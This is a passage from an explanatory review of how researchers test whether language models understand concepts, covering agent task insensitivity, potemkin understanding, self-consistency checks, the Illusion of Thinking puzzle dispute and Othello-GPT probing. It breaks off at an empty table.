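Language models increasingly work as agents, which take a series of actions to complete a task. Researchers can therefore use a version of the second design that keeps the setting the same and changes the user's goal. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) started with an extreme case. They stopped recorded tasks partway through and replaced the task description with "xxxx", leaving the earlier actions and the current situation in place. They told the models that asking for clarification was allowed. GPT-5.6-Sol acted anyway in 37% of its responses in a simulated science laboratory, 81% in a simulated household and 95% in a simulated online shop.

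That can be reasonable. If an agent has picked up a book and walked to a shelf, the user probably wants the book on the shelf, and a human assistant might make the same guess. In household situations that suggested a specific next step, GPT-5.6-Sol acted 99.7% of the time, compared with 29% when it still had a choice to make.

This defence is weaker for Liu and colleagues' other test. They gave agents a new, complete task in the same situation, chosen so that the originally recorded action was wrong. In one case, the open-weight model Qwen3-8B correctly restated that it had to put two mobile phones in a safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. The longer the tested models were trained on recorded examples, the more likely they were to repeat the old action.

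The cause is probably similar to what went wrong with the Pong agents. In each recorded example, the next action fits both the goal and the situation, so a model can learn to predict it from the situation alone. When Liu and colleagues added a training penalty that made the model's predictions depend more on the goal, the 8-billion-parameter model's average success on unfamiliar tasks rose from 42.5% to 47.6%. The improvement is modest, and these models were much smaller than GPT-5.6-Sol, but it suggests that the problem comes partly from the training and that better training can reduce it.

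### Right answers from the wrong rule

A model can also pass an altered test by using a shortcut that still works after the change. Researchers can look for this by asking the model for the rule it used as well as the answer. ConceptARC is a collection of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Several puzzles express the same concept, such as "inside", in different ways.

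Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute tested reasoning models on grid puzzles, checking the rules the models stated as well as the grids they produced. They found that models could do very well by using "surface-level 'shortcuts'", according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* Suppose a puzzle's rule is to remove the shape that lies inside another. If that shape is also the smallest in every example, "remove the smallest shape" will give the same answers.

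This check can catch a shortcut that nobody thought to test for, which was the main difficulty with the small moons in the star and moon pictures. However, the rule a model states may not be the one it used. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that the text a reasoning model writes doesn't necessarily reflect what happens inside it. A stated shortcut therefore still needs testing. In the invented example, the test would be a grid in which the smallest shape lies outside the others, so that the two rules give different answers.

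### Easy questions, asked more than once

How much a change affects language models now depends a good deal on the kind of change. New names and numbers in school problems lower strong models' scores only slightly, and reasoning has made models better at altered stories, at least when the story states what the alteration implies. Models still have trouble when a story leaves those consequences unstated, or when the setting suggests a different goal from the one the user gave. Changes to order and symbols can also affect them, and reasoning has not removed either problem.

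*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent measure of how often leading models fail on questions that people find easy. Its 544 questions test skills such as counting, simple arithmetic and following instructions. In one, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the questions form 136 families, each with one original and three variations in wording, objects or layout.

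The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required them to be consistently right across repeated tries and variations within a family of questions, their average fell to 86%. The best of the five, which Faisal identifies as GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

Occasional random slips would explain much of that fall. If a model has a 97% chance of getting each answer right, independently of the others, it will get four in a row right about 89% of the time, since $0.97^4\approx0.89$. So the lower figure doesn't by itself show that the models depend on surface details. That would require the errors to cluster on particular variations, with a model reliably right about one wording and reliably wrong about another. The choice of questions also makes the models look worse than they would on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues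 kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries. The lower figure is still the one that matters to someone who needs an answer to be right every time, whatever causes the errors.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text and symbols. A person who miscounts the mugs in a blurred photograph may still understand counting, and a model that misjudges where the steam is may likewise have a problem with vision rather than understanding. Describing the same picture in words would help to separate the two, because a model that then gave the right number of mugs must have had trouble seeing them.

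## Does passing an exam written for people show that a model has the concepts?

A biology exam covers a tiny fraction of the possible questions, but we still take a good mark as evidence that a student knows some biology. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this inference works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, and examiners choose questions that expose them. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will reveal the mistake. Developers test language models on many of the same exams. If models misunderstand things in ways that people don't, they might pass without having the concepts.

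### Keystone questions

Mancoridis and colleagues treat a concept as a rule for sorting text into valid and invalid. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be all the strings relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation is a function $f:\mathcal{X}\to\{0,1\}$ that gives 1 to the strings it counts as valid. One interpretation, $f^*$, is correct. $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations that people might hold, and $\mathcal{F}_l$ is the set that language models might hold. A keystone set $S$ is a minimal set of strings for which

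$$f\in\mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and }\ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all } x\in S \quad\Rightarrow\quad f=f^*$$

In other words, nobody can get the keystone questions right and still have the concept wrong.

Suppose people misread the ABAB rhyme scheme in only two ways. Some think neighbouring lines rhyme, and others think only the second and fourth lines have to. The table shows how each group would judge a correct definition and three poems, given by the last word of each line.

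| Interpretation | "Line 1 rhymes with 3, and 2 with 4" | day, light, way, night | day, way, light, night | day, light, tree, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | valid | valid | invalid | invalid |
| Person who rhymes neighbouring lines | invalid | invalid | valid | invalid |
| Person who rhymes only lines 2 and 4 | invalid | valid | invalid | valid |
| A possible model | valid | valid | valid | invalid |

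The definition is a keystone on its own, because everyone who misreads the scheme rejects it. The "way" poem and the "tree" poem together make another, because each of the two mistakes leads to a wrong answer on one of them. The model in the last row passes both keystones, but it also accepts a poem in which neighbouring lines rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues call such an error a potemkin, after the sham Potemkin villages. Four strings allow 16 possible interpretations, eight of which accept the definition. People hold only the correct one of those eight, but a model might hold any of them.

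Keystones are therefore a valid test for models if $\mathcal{F}_l=\mathcal{F}_h$, but validity only requires that no wrong interpretation in $\mathcal{F}_l$ passes $S$. A model could make mistakes that no person makes without invalidating the exam, as long as the exam detects them. If a wrong interpretation does pass, a high score still predicts high scores on similar exams, but not how well the model will use the concepts elsewhere.

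### Defining a concept and using it

To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts, using the definitions as keystones. The concepts were 12 literary techniques (such as slant rhyme), 9 ideas from game theory (such as Pareto optimality) and 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). The researchers judged 94.2% of the definitions correct.

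Models that defined a concept correctly then had to use it in three tasks. In the classification task, they judged whether something was an example of the concept. In the generation task, they wrote an example that met extra conditions, such as being about friendship and including the word "gravity". In the editing task, they changed a text so that it became an example or stopped being one, for instance by filling in the missing section of a haiku.

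The potemkin rate is the share of these tasks that a model got wrong after defining the concept correctly. Guessing gets half of the classification questions right, so for that task the researchers doubled the share of wrong answers:

$$\text{potemkin rate}=\frac{1-\text{accuracy}}{0.5}$$

A rate of 1 means that the model did no better than chance.

| Model | Classification, potemkin rate | Classification, wrong | Generation, wrong | Editing, wrong |
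|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.5 | 0.49 | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini-2.0 | 0.54 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| Llama-3.3 | 0.57 | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All | 0.55 | 28% | 40% | 40% |

In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked about the result, it seemed to recognise that the words didn't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that no human would give this combination of answers.

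### Would people do better?

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. If so, being able to define a concept doesn't show that even a person understands it, and a model that can define a Nash equilibrium but not find one may be failing as those students do. Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. In one test, they required models to classify several examples correctly as well as give the definition, then asked them ten more questions. Performance improved only modestly. So a model can define a concept, classify a few examples correctly and still make mistakes later, but we don't know how often a person would, because nobody gave the same questions to people.

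The study's biggest weakness is that it has no human comparison, since its central claim is that models fail in ways people don't. The paper gives examples of mistakes that someone with the concept wouldn't make, but the researchers selected them for that purpose, so they don't show how common such mistakes are. The LessWrong author doubts that people would fail 20–30% of the time. That seems right for rhymes, but some of the game-theory tasks look difficult for anyone. One asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes, sometimes with no number repeated. A model that repeats a number by mistake may still understand Pareto optimality. Two models got every generation task in game theory wrong, and the average failure rate across the seven models was about 71%, compared with about 16% for the biases.

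The post also objects that doubling makes the failure rates look larger. That is true, but doubling also shows how close a model is to guessing. The post then mistakenly halves the rates for generation and editing, which Mancoridis and colleagues had not doubled, and so gives a failure rate of 20% for those tasks instead of 40%.

Some of the answers counted as correct are debatable. For the classification task on biases, the researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether each post showed a given bias, and the majority view was counted as correct. Whether a worried boyfriend is showing "naive cynicism" is partly a matter of opinion, so a model could disagree with the psychologists without misunderstanding the term. Models did worst on these posts, getting about 35% wrong on average. But they also got about 27%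 wrong for literary techniques and 21% for game theory, where the right answers are usually clearer. Debatable answers could explain some of the failures, but probably not most of them.

### Models that reject their own examples

Another of the study's procedures needs no outside labels. Nine models each wrote five examples and five non-examples of every concept. In a separate query, each model then judged whether its own text was an example. The models contradicted themselves 11% of the time overall. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o and only about 2% for two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

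A model that offers a rhyme and then rejects it has treated one string as both valid and invalid, so no single function $f$ describes how it uses the concept. This differs from a consistent misconception, such as believing that haikus have an eight-syllable line, because a person with that belief would write and accept the same wrong poems.

A related procedure started with questions from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. When a model got a question right, it wrote five more about the same concept, answered them and graded its own answers. It also wrote and graded subtly wrong versions of the answers, as a check for models that approve everything. The grades differed from the expected ones 31% of the time. In one case, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, then disagreed with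 its own answer.

Mancoridis and colleagues call the result a lower bound on potemkins, because a model may also approve its own wrong answers. It is more convincing as a lower bound on errors of any kind, since it also counts arithmetic mistakes and ambiguous questions that the model wrote. Such errors may be why o3-mini contradicted itself 33% of the time on this test, although it almost never rejected its own examples.

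A model's writing and judging may also differ because what it writes depends partly on how common an answer is. As Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, a model asked to name a noble gas will probably choose helium far more often than oganesson, even if it would accept both. The same tendency can favour a wrong answer. When the task was to write an email with at least ten placeholders, the model gave a higher probability to a short email with too few than to a correct one, although it rejected the short email when acting as judge.

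Rodriguez and colleagues correct for this by comparing the probability $p_G(y)$ that a model gives answer $y$ when asked for a correct answer with the probability $p_{G'}(y)$ that it gives $y$ when asked for an incorrect one:

$$\log p_G(y)-\log p_{G'}(y)$$

A common phrase is likely in both cases, so its commonness roughly cancels out. The researchers then trained models so that this score ranked answers in the same order as the models' own judgements did. On a standard measure of how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones, the models gained up to 7.3 points over the best earlier method, and they judged answers as well as before. The training also used some answers labelled right or wrong, so the gain may not come entirely from the models' own judgements. Still, the result suggests that models sometimes contradict themselves because they fail to use a distinction they can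 already draw.

### What newer models do

The models in the 2025 study date from 2024 and early 2025. The closest thing to a retest is *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), which ran 12 kinds of self-check on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models accepted their own valid examples 94% of the time and identified their deliberately invalid ones as invalid 83% of the time. These rates average about 88%, close to the 89% agreement in the earlier study.

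The average doesn't show that models have failed to improve, because Mistral Large pulled it down by confirming only 28% of its invalid examples. GPT-5 was consistent about 98% of the time on valid examples and 96% on invalid ones. Results also depend heavily on the test. GPT-4o, which was so often inconsistent in 2025, did almost perfectly on several of the new checks, which used different concepts and wording.

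Models still did poorly on other checks. In one, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then tried to answer it. GPT-5.2 chose that option only about 30% of the time, not much better than the 20% expected from guessing among five options, although it had answered the original questions correctly. The test used few questions, and if a model failed to remove the original right answer when rewriting a question, it may have been correct to choose that answer again.

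Even perfect agreement would be weak evidence that a model has a concept right, because a model with a consistent misconception would agree with itself too. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that more self-consistent models repeated more medical mistakes from a list that doctors had confirmed, after allowing for the models' scores on a medical exam. Within a single model, though, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes about it. A tendency to say yes might explain part of the pattern, since "yes" counts as agreement in all the checks on examples and properties. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this tendency from real consistency.

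None of these checks repeats the comparison between defining a concept and using it. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), which tested two small models in a simulated market where sellers compete over location, comes closer. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in up to a third of cases but carried one out in only 1 of 135. GPT-5-mini did better, and in one of the five test conditions it described a correct strategy in 25.9% of cases and carried one out equally often. Even in that condition, it seems to have described the right strategy and then failed to follow it in 14.8% of cases. But both models usually failed to describe a correct strategy, so most of their failures were not potemkins.

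### Do models make the mistakes people make?

Whether exams for people are valid tests of models depends on how the models go wrong. Lower failure rates would be good news about the models, but would not by themselves show that the exams are valid. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) compared models with real students on 3,202 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so a model choosing among them at random would pick the students' most common mistake a third of the time. When the models answered by letter, between 49% and 59% of their wrong answers matched that mistake. When the researchers scored the text of each option separately, 39% to 44% did.

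So the models' mistakes overlapped with the students' but were far from identical. These were open models of up to 72 billion parameters, and current ones may differ. A multiple-choice test also can't reveal most mistakes that are peculiar to models, because the wrong options are ones an examiner thought might tempt a student. A model that misunderstood a concept in a way no student has would still have to choose one of the options, and might well choose the right one.

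Evidence about which questions are difficult supports the same conclusion. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) compared a model's probability of answering each question correctly with the proportion of people who did. The correlations were highest on one set of reading questions, at 0.32 to 0.56, and were not clearly higher for larger models. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of mistakes, since a model could share every human misconception and still do badly on different questions than people do.

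The validity condition would therefore still apply even if current models made almost no errors on the 32 concepts. The likelihood argument leads to the same condition, because a high mark is evidence of understanding only if a model without the concept would probably have scored lower. Examiners have spent generations learning what mistakes students make. To write keystone questions for models, they would need similar knowledge of models' mistakes, such as following a familiar plot when a story leaves an important consequence unstated. They would also have to keep checking for new mistakes, because a new training method could introduce some that the old questions don't test for.

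## When is a failure evidence against understanding?

A model can fail an exam on material it understands, just as it can pass one despite gaps in its understanding. The likelihood ratio applies to failures as well as high scores, so a failure is evidence against understanding only to the extent that a system with understanding would have been less likely to fail than one without it.

Babies drop even their favourite toys, but this is weak evidence that they don't know objects fall, because they have poor control of their hands and would drop toys either way. Psychologists avoided this problem by showing infants puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated. The infants stared longer at the floating objects, as if surprised. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should take the same care with machines.

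Removing an obstacle can also make a failure stronger evidence against understanding. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers don't learn to speak, but that may be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore had a human family raise a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which is much better evidence that chimpanzees can't learn a human language than their failure to speak.

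### Fair comparisons with people

Firestone suggests that one way to make a comparison fair is to give machines the limits that people have. Changes to a photograph that are too small for people to see can make an image-recognition network call a cat a dog. Many researchers took this as a sign that networks process images very differently from people, but the network receives the exact pixels, while a person sees the picture through an imperfect eye. When Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several networks, the changes needed to fool them added doglike features that people could see. People shown the picture briefly also called it a dog.

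Researchers can also test people under the same limits as a machine. A network that labels a meaningless striped pattern "crossword puzzle" may have had to choose from a fixed list, with no way to answer "none of these". When Zhou and Firestone gave people a similar choice, the participants agreed with the network more often than chance. This makes the network's answer less bizarre, though it doesn't show that the network knew the pattern wasn't a crossword.

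A fair comparison between people and neural networks sometimes needs different test materials for each. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply if the patch shrinks slightly further. Networks' accuracy seemed to decline gradually, but Funke and colleagues noticed that earlier tests had used patches selected for people. With patches selected for networks, the networks' accuracy also dropped sharply.

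Firestone mainly asks whether machines process images as people do, but a system could understand something by an unfamiliar method. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for dismissing a method just because people don't use it. For example, a model that adds numbers by a general procedure that no school teaches can still add.

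### Demands unrelated to the ability

Millière and Rathkopf also describe "auxiliary oversight", the mistake of assuming that a failure always shows a missing ability. A test may require skills unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. For example, to find out whether a model knows English grammar, researchers can show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which is grammatical, 1 or 2. The model then has to understand the question and the numbering as well as the grammar. Researchers can instead check directly which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Hu and Frank (2024) found in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* that models generally scored higher with the direct comparison.

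Reducing such demands is different from making a test easier. Hu and Frank point out that larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, whereas putting the same sums into stories changes what else the test-taker has to do.

People and models can also face different demands on what looks like the same test. In a nested sentence such as "The keys that the man by the doors holds are rusty", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", despite the nouns in between. Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled difficult nested sentences better than language models. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given no indication of what the task was. According to Millière and Rathkopf, when Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced.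 The examples might have taught the models something new instead of just revealing an ability they already had. But the training might also have taught the people something new, so the original comparison was unfair either way.

Other limits come from the system itself. One experimental model had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone making lamps from glow sticks in jars, who had to buy larger jars because the ___ were too big. It favoured "jars" after a few internal steps but switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks", when given more. A network can also contain a good method that something else overrides, as when later layers of Leela's chess network discarded the right move. Millière and Rathkopf describe small networks that had learned a general way of adding but still made mistakes because memorised answers interfered.

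It isn't always obvious which of a task's demands are unrelated to the ability being tested. Webb and colleagues reported that language models matched people on puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell scrambled the alphabet, and the models did worse. Webb's group replied that the new puzzles required counting positions in the scrambled alphabet, which models do badly. Millière and Rathkopf treat a demand as auxiliary if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability. Counting seems a borderline case, since working out what comes next in an unfamiliar order is arguably part of seeing the analogy. Numbering the letters for the model would help to settle this, because if the model still failed, counting would not be the explanation.

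### Mistakes that people make too

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, found that both people and models such as GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 are more likely to accept an invalid argument when its conclusion is believable. For example, most people can see that this argument is invalid: all students read, and some people who read are professors, so some students are professors. If "are professors" is replaced with "write essays", many will accept the argument, although the logic is the same. In one earlier experiment, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions 90% of the time.

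They also used a card puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and four cards show D, F, 3 and 7. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule "if a card has a D, it has a 3 on the other side". The correct choice is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 3 could. Most people choose the 3 instead of the 7. In earlier research, even mathematicians got fewer than half of such puzzles right. People often do better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show people's drinks or ages.

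Lampinen and colleagues made participants choose exactly two cards, so guessing would have been right one time in six. People overall did not do significantly better than chance, and the larger models generally did better than people. Only the slowest 15% of people beat chance, and they did so only on realistic rules.

Most people probably understand conditional rules in familiar settings but have a much weaker grasp of the abstract form. They use the word "if" correctly every day, so we don't conclude from their errors that they fail to understand it. But the errors seem to be more than slips, because very few people got everything right even after Wason explained the mistake and gave examples. We should be able to conclude the same about a model that makes the same errors.

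Critics can easily overestimate how well people perform. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls measuring other minds against an inflated picture of human ability "anthropofabulation", and *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that it threatens comparisons between people and neural networks. Futrell and Mahowald describe a test that asked models to suppose that "glart" can mean both a kind of alien and the act of pleasing, then to say whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Both are professional linguists, and they weren't sure how to answer. Some model errors, though, have no obvious human parallel, such as explaining a rhyme scheme correctly and then completing a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme.

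### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

The best-known argument from failure concerns puzzles that researchers can enlarge without changing the rules. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI four such puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move $n$ disks, you move the top $n-1$ out of the way, move the largest, and then move the others back on top of it. The number of moves is therefore

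$$M(n)=2M(n-1)+1=2^n-1$$

which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. The other puzzles involve swapping two rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

The models solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size they got almost none right. On the Tower of Hanoi, this began at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had not reached their length limit. When Shojaee and colleagues put the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same size. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

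Critics soon attributed the failures to the test. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the language model Claude, calculated that at about 10 tokens per move, a 13-disk solution would need about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 some models were allowed. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks. But an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggests that models stop before reaching it because the answer is getting long. That would explain unfinished lists better than wrong moves, and Shojaee and colleagues report that the first failure with eight disks typically came at around move 40.

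Small errors also accumulate over a long solution. If a model gets each move right with probability $p$, it completes $m$ moves without a mistake with probability $p^m$. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, note that even a model with 99.99% accuracy per move would finish the 8,191 moves of a 13-disk puzzle only 44% of the time:

$$0.9999^{8191}\approx0.44$$

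However, a constant rate of slips doesn't fit the results well. A model that typically slipped around move 40 should fail the 31-move puzzle about half the time, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. It also made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10 disks. The chance of a slip seems to depend on the size of the puzzle as well as the number of moves.

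*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the output-limit explanation directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still struggled at around eight disks, so output length can't be the whole explanation. But errors could still accumulate across requests. A model that got each move right 99.7% of the time would complete the 255 moves needed for eight disks in fewer than half of its attempts, and Gemini had only ten attempts at each size.

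River Crossing had a worse flaw, because the original study counted models as failing when they didn't solve impossible puzzles. With a three-person boat, there is no solution for more than five pairs. Shojaee and colleagues withdrew those cases and pointed out that the models they tested had mostly failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better on solvable versions, reliably solving a puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, but it had trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

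The success with 100 pairs is less impressive than it looks. Two pairs can cross together and one can bring the boat back, so each round trip moves one pair. Ninety-eight round trips and a final crossing take 197 moves, and every actor stays with their own agent throughout. A three-person boat can't hold two pairs, so the solver has to split pairs up and find safe combinations. Gemini's trouble with this version is more informative about its planning ability, although people might well find it difficult too.

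### Tools, and the disagreement in 2026

Critics also objected that the models had not been allowed to write programs. Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, and reports very high accuracy in a small number of trials. The standard program is short and famous, so a model could have memorized it. Khan and colleagues' River Crossing results are harder to explain by memorization. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes answered that a solvable five-pair puzzle was impossible. With tools, it simulated its first plan for a 20-pair puzzle, found that the plan failed, and went on to solve the puzzle. GPT-4o also had tools, but it ran a faulty plan and didn't detect the mistake.

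Shojaee and colleagues compare a model using tools to a student using software in an integration exam, where the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands. The comparison is fair for a program that tries every possible crossing, because the computer does the searching. It is less fair for o4-mini's 20-pair solution, because the model had to recognise why its plan had failed and choose a better one.

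The models' failure to solve the Tower of Hanoi even when given the method is good evidence that they couldn't carry out a long procedure reliably, since not knowing the method can't explain it. It is weaker evidence that they didn't grasp how the puzzle works.

In 2026 Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were wrong. He attributed them to a training quirk in now-obsolete models and said models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks the paper exposed a limit on how many steps a model has learned to follow. In his view, newer models have raised this limit unevenly, probably without learning the underlying algorithm in most cases. Neither offered new results on the puzzles, and Bubeck said it would be interesting to revisit them. The counting study described earlier found similar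 sharp limits in 2026 models, which gives Kambhampati's view some support. But counting identical symbols is a different task, so Bubeck could still be right about these puzzles.

A better test would include only solvable puzzles and define success clearly. The blocks puzzle in the original study asked for a solution with the fewest possible moves, which is much harder to find than just a valid solution, although Lawsen notes that the scoring accepted any valid one. The test should also show the model where every disk is, so that it doesn't have to remember the positions. *LEAD* (2026) uses a version in which the model sees only the current position, then gives one move and the resulting position. Researchers can then tell a badly chosen move from a good move that the model recorded incorrectly.

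Researchers could also start from unusual positions, where reciting the standard solution wouldn't help, and give people the same written puzzles without a physical tower. One slip in 300 moves would then be weak evidence against understanding. If a model often made wrong moves from a clearly described position, with plenty of room to reason, that would be good evidence that it didn't grasp how the disks constrain one another.

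### Can a defender excuse any failure?

A sceptic may reply that whenever a model fails, its defenders can propose another hidden limit and ask for another test. Hu and Frank concede that their notion of a task demand is informal, so the definition doesn't prevent this.

But anyone who dismisses every failure on a test as uninformative can't count the successes as evidence of understanding. If a system that understands is just as likely to fail as one that doesn't, it is also just as likely to pass. A failure can still be much weaker evidence than a success. Suppose a system with understanding would fail a very demanding test 80% of the time and one without it 99% of the time. Failing then lowers the odds of understanding by only about a fifth, while passing multiplies them by 20.

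A claim that task demands hid a system's understanding should also lead to predictions that could turn out wrong. Extra demands tend to hide more of what young children know than of what older children know, so Hu and Frank predicted that they would affect weaker language models more. They tested 13 models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. Lowering the demands helped smaller models significantly more on analogies, word prediction and grammar. The difference wasn't significant on trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. They also found the predicted pattern on analogies and word prediction when they compared earlier and later stages of one model's training.

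These results support the idea that task demands affect performance, but the less demanding test isn't always correct. Some less demanding tests let the model choose between given answers, which can contain cues to the right one, as they did in BERT's argument test.

Some failures cannot reasonably be explained away. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge relations between simple shapes. The networks could learn to tell whether two shapes touched or whether one was inside the other, but did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone considers the obvious excuses and rejects them all, because the shapes were easy to see, the people and the networks chose between the same two answers, and even ducklings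 can do similar tasks.

He draws a conclusion only about those kinds of network, and the evidence supports nothing broader. Futrell and Mahowald similarly warn against treating the limits of today's language models as limits on what any language model could do. KataGo's losses are informative for much the same reason as the failures on matching shapes. It receives the exact position of every stone, and it kept losing to ring attacks even with more search and more training, so neither poor perception nor a lack of time explains why it misjudges the rings.

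## Do models of board games and arithmetic represent the domain inside?

Two systems can get the same score by different methods, and looking inside them can show which method each one uses. For example, one program might name legal moves in the board game Othello by keeping track of the discs on the board, while another relies on which moves tended to follow which in old games. If both are nearly always right, their scores won't distinguish them, but finding a record of the board inside one of them could, because the second method doesn't require one.

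Researchers have looked for an internal representation of the board in Othello-GPT, a small language model trained only on lists of moves. Othello players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour, sometimes along several lines at once. A list of moves therefore shows which squares are occupied, but working out whose disc is on each square requires tracking the flips.

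### Finding a board in a list of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token named a square, such as E3, and the network learned to predict the next one. Nobody gave it the rules or any sign that there was a board. In new games its top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. It can't have done this by memorising whole games, because a copy trained without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02% on games with that opening.

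They then trained probes to read from the network's activity whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which can only add up the activity with fixed weights, got at least 20% of squares wrong. Nonlinear probes, which are more flexible, got as few as 1.7% wrong. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a flexible probe might itself compute the board from traces of the moves. Nonlinear probes trained on an untrained network, a partial check also used in the AlphaZero study, got about 26% of squares wrong.

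In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to read whether an Othello disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These probes were up to 99.6% accurate, while earlier linear probes for black and white had reached only 75%. A black disc that stays in place without being flipped is "mine" on black's turn and "yours" on white's, so the network's code for it switches every move, and no fixed set of linear weights can pick out "black". The network's code also suits the game better, because the rule for trapping discs is the same for both players when stated in terms of "mine" and "yours".

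### Changing one square

Probes can't show whether the network uses its internal representation of the board, so both teams changed that representation. Suppose a row contains an empty square, then a white disc, then a black one. Black can legally play on the empty square. If we change the network's activity so that the probe reads the white disc as black, a network that relies on this representation should stop predicting that move.

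Li and colleagues adjusted the activity in small steps, over several layers, until the probe gave the new reading. Nanda and colleagues simply added the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activity $x$:

$$x' = x+\alpha\,d$$

where $d$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the size of the push. If the altered board allowed five legal moves, they compared those with the network's top five predictions. Each wrong prediction counts as two errors, an illegal move included and a legal one left out.

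| Change to the internal board | Average errors without the change | Average errors with it |
|---|---|---|
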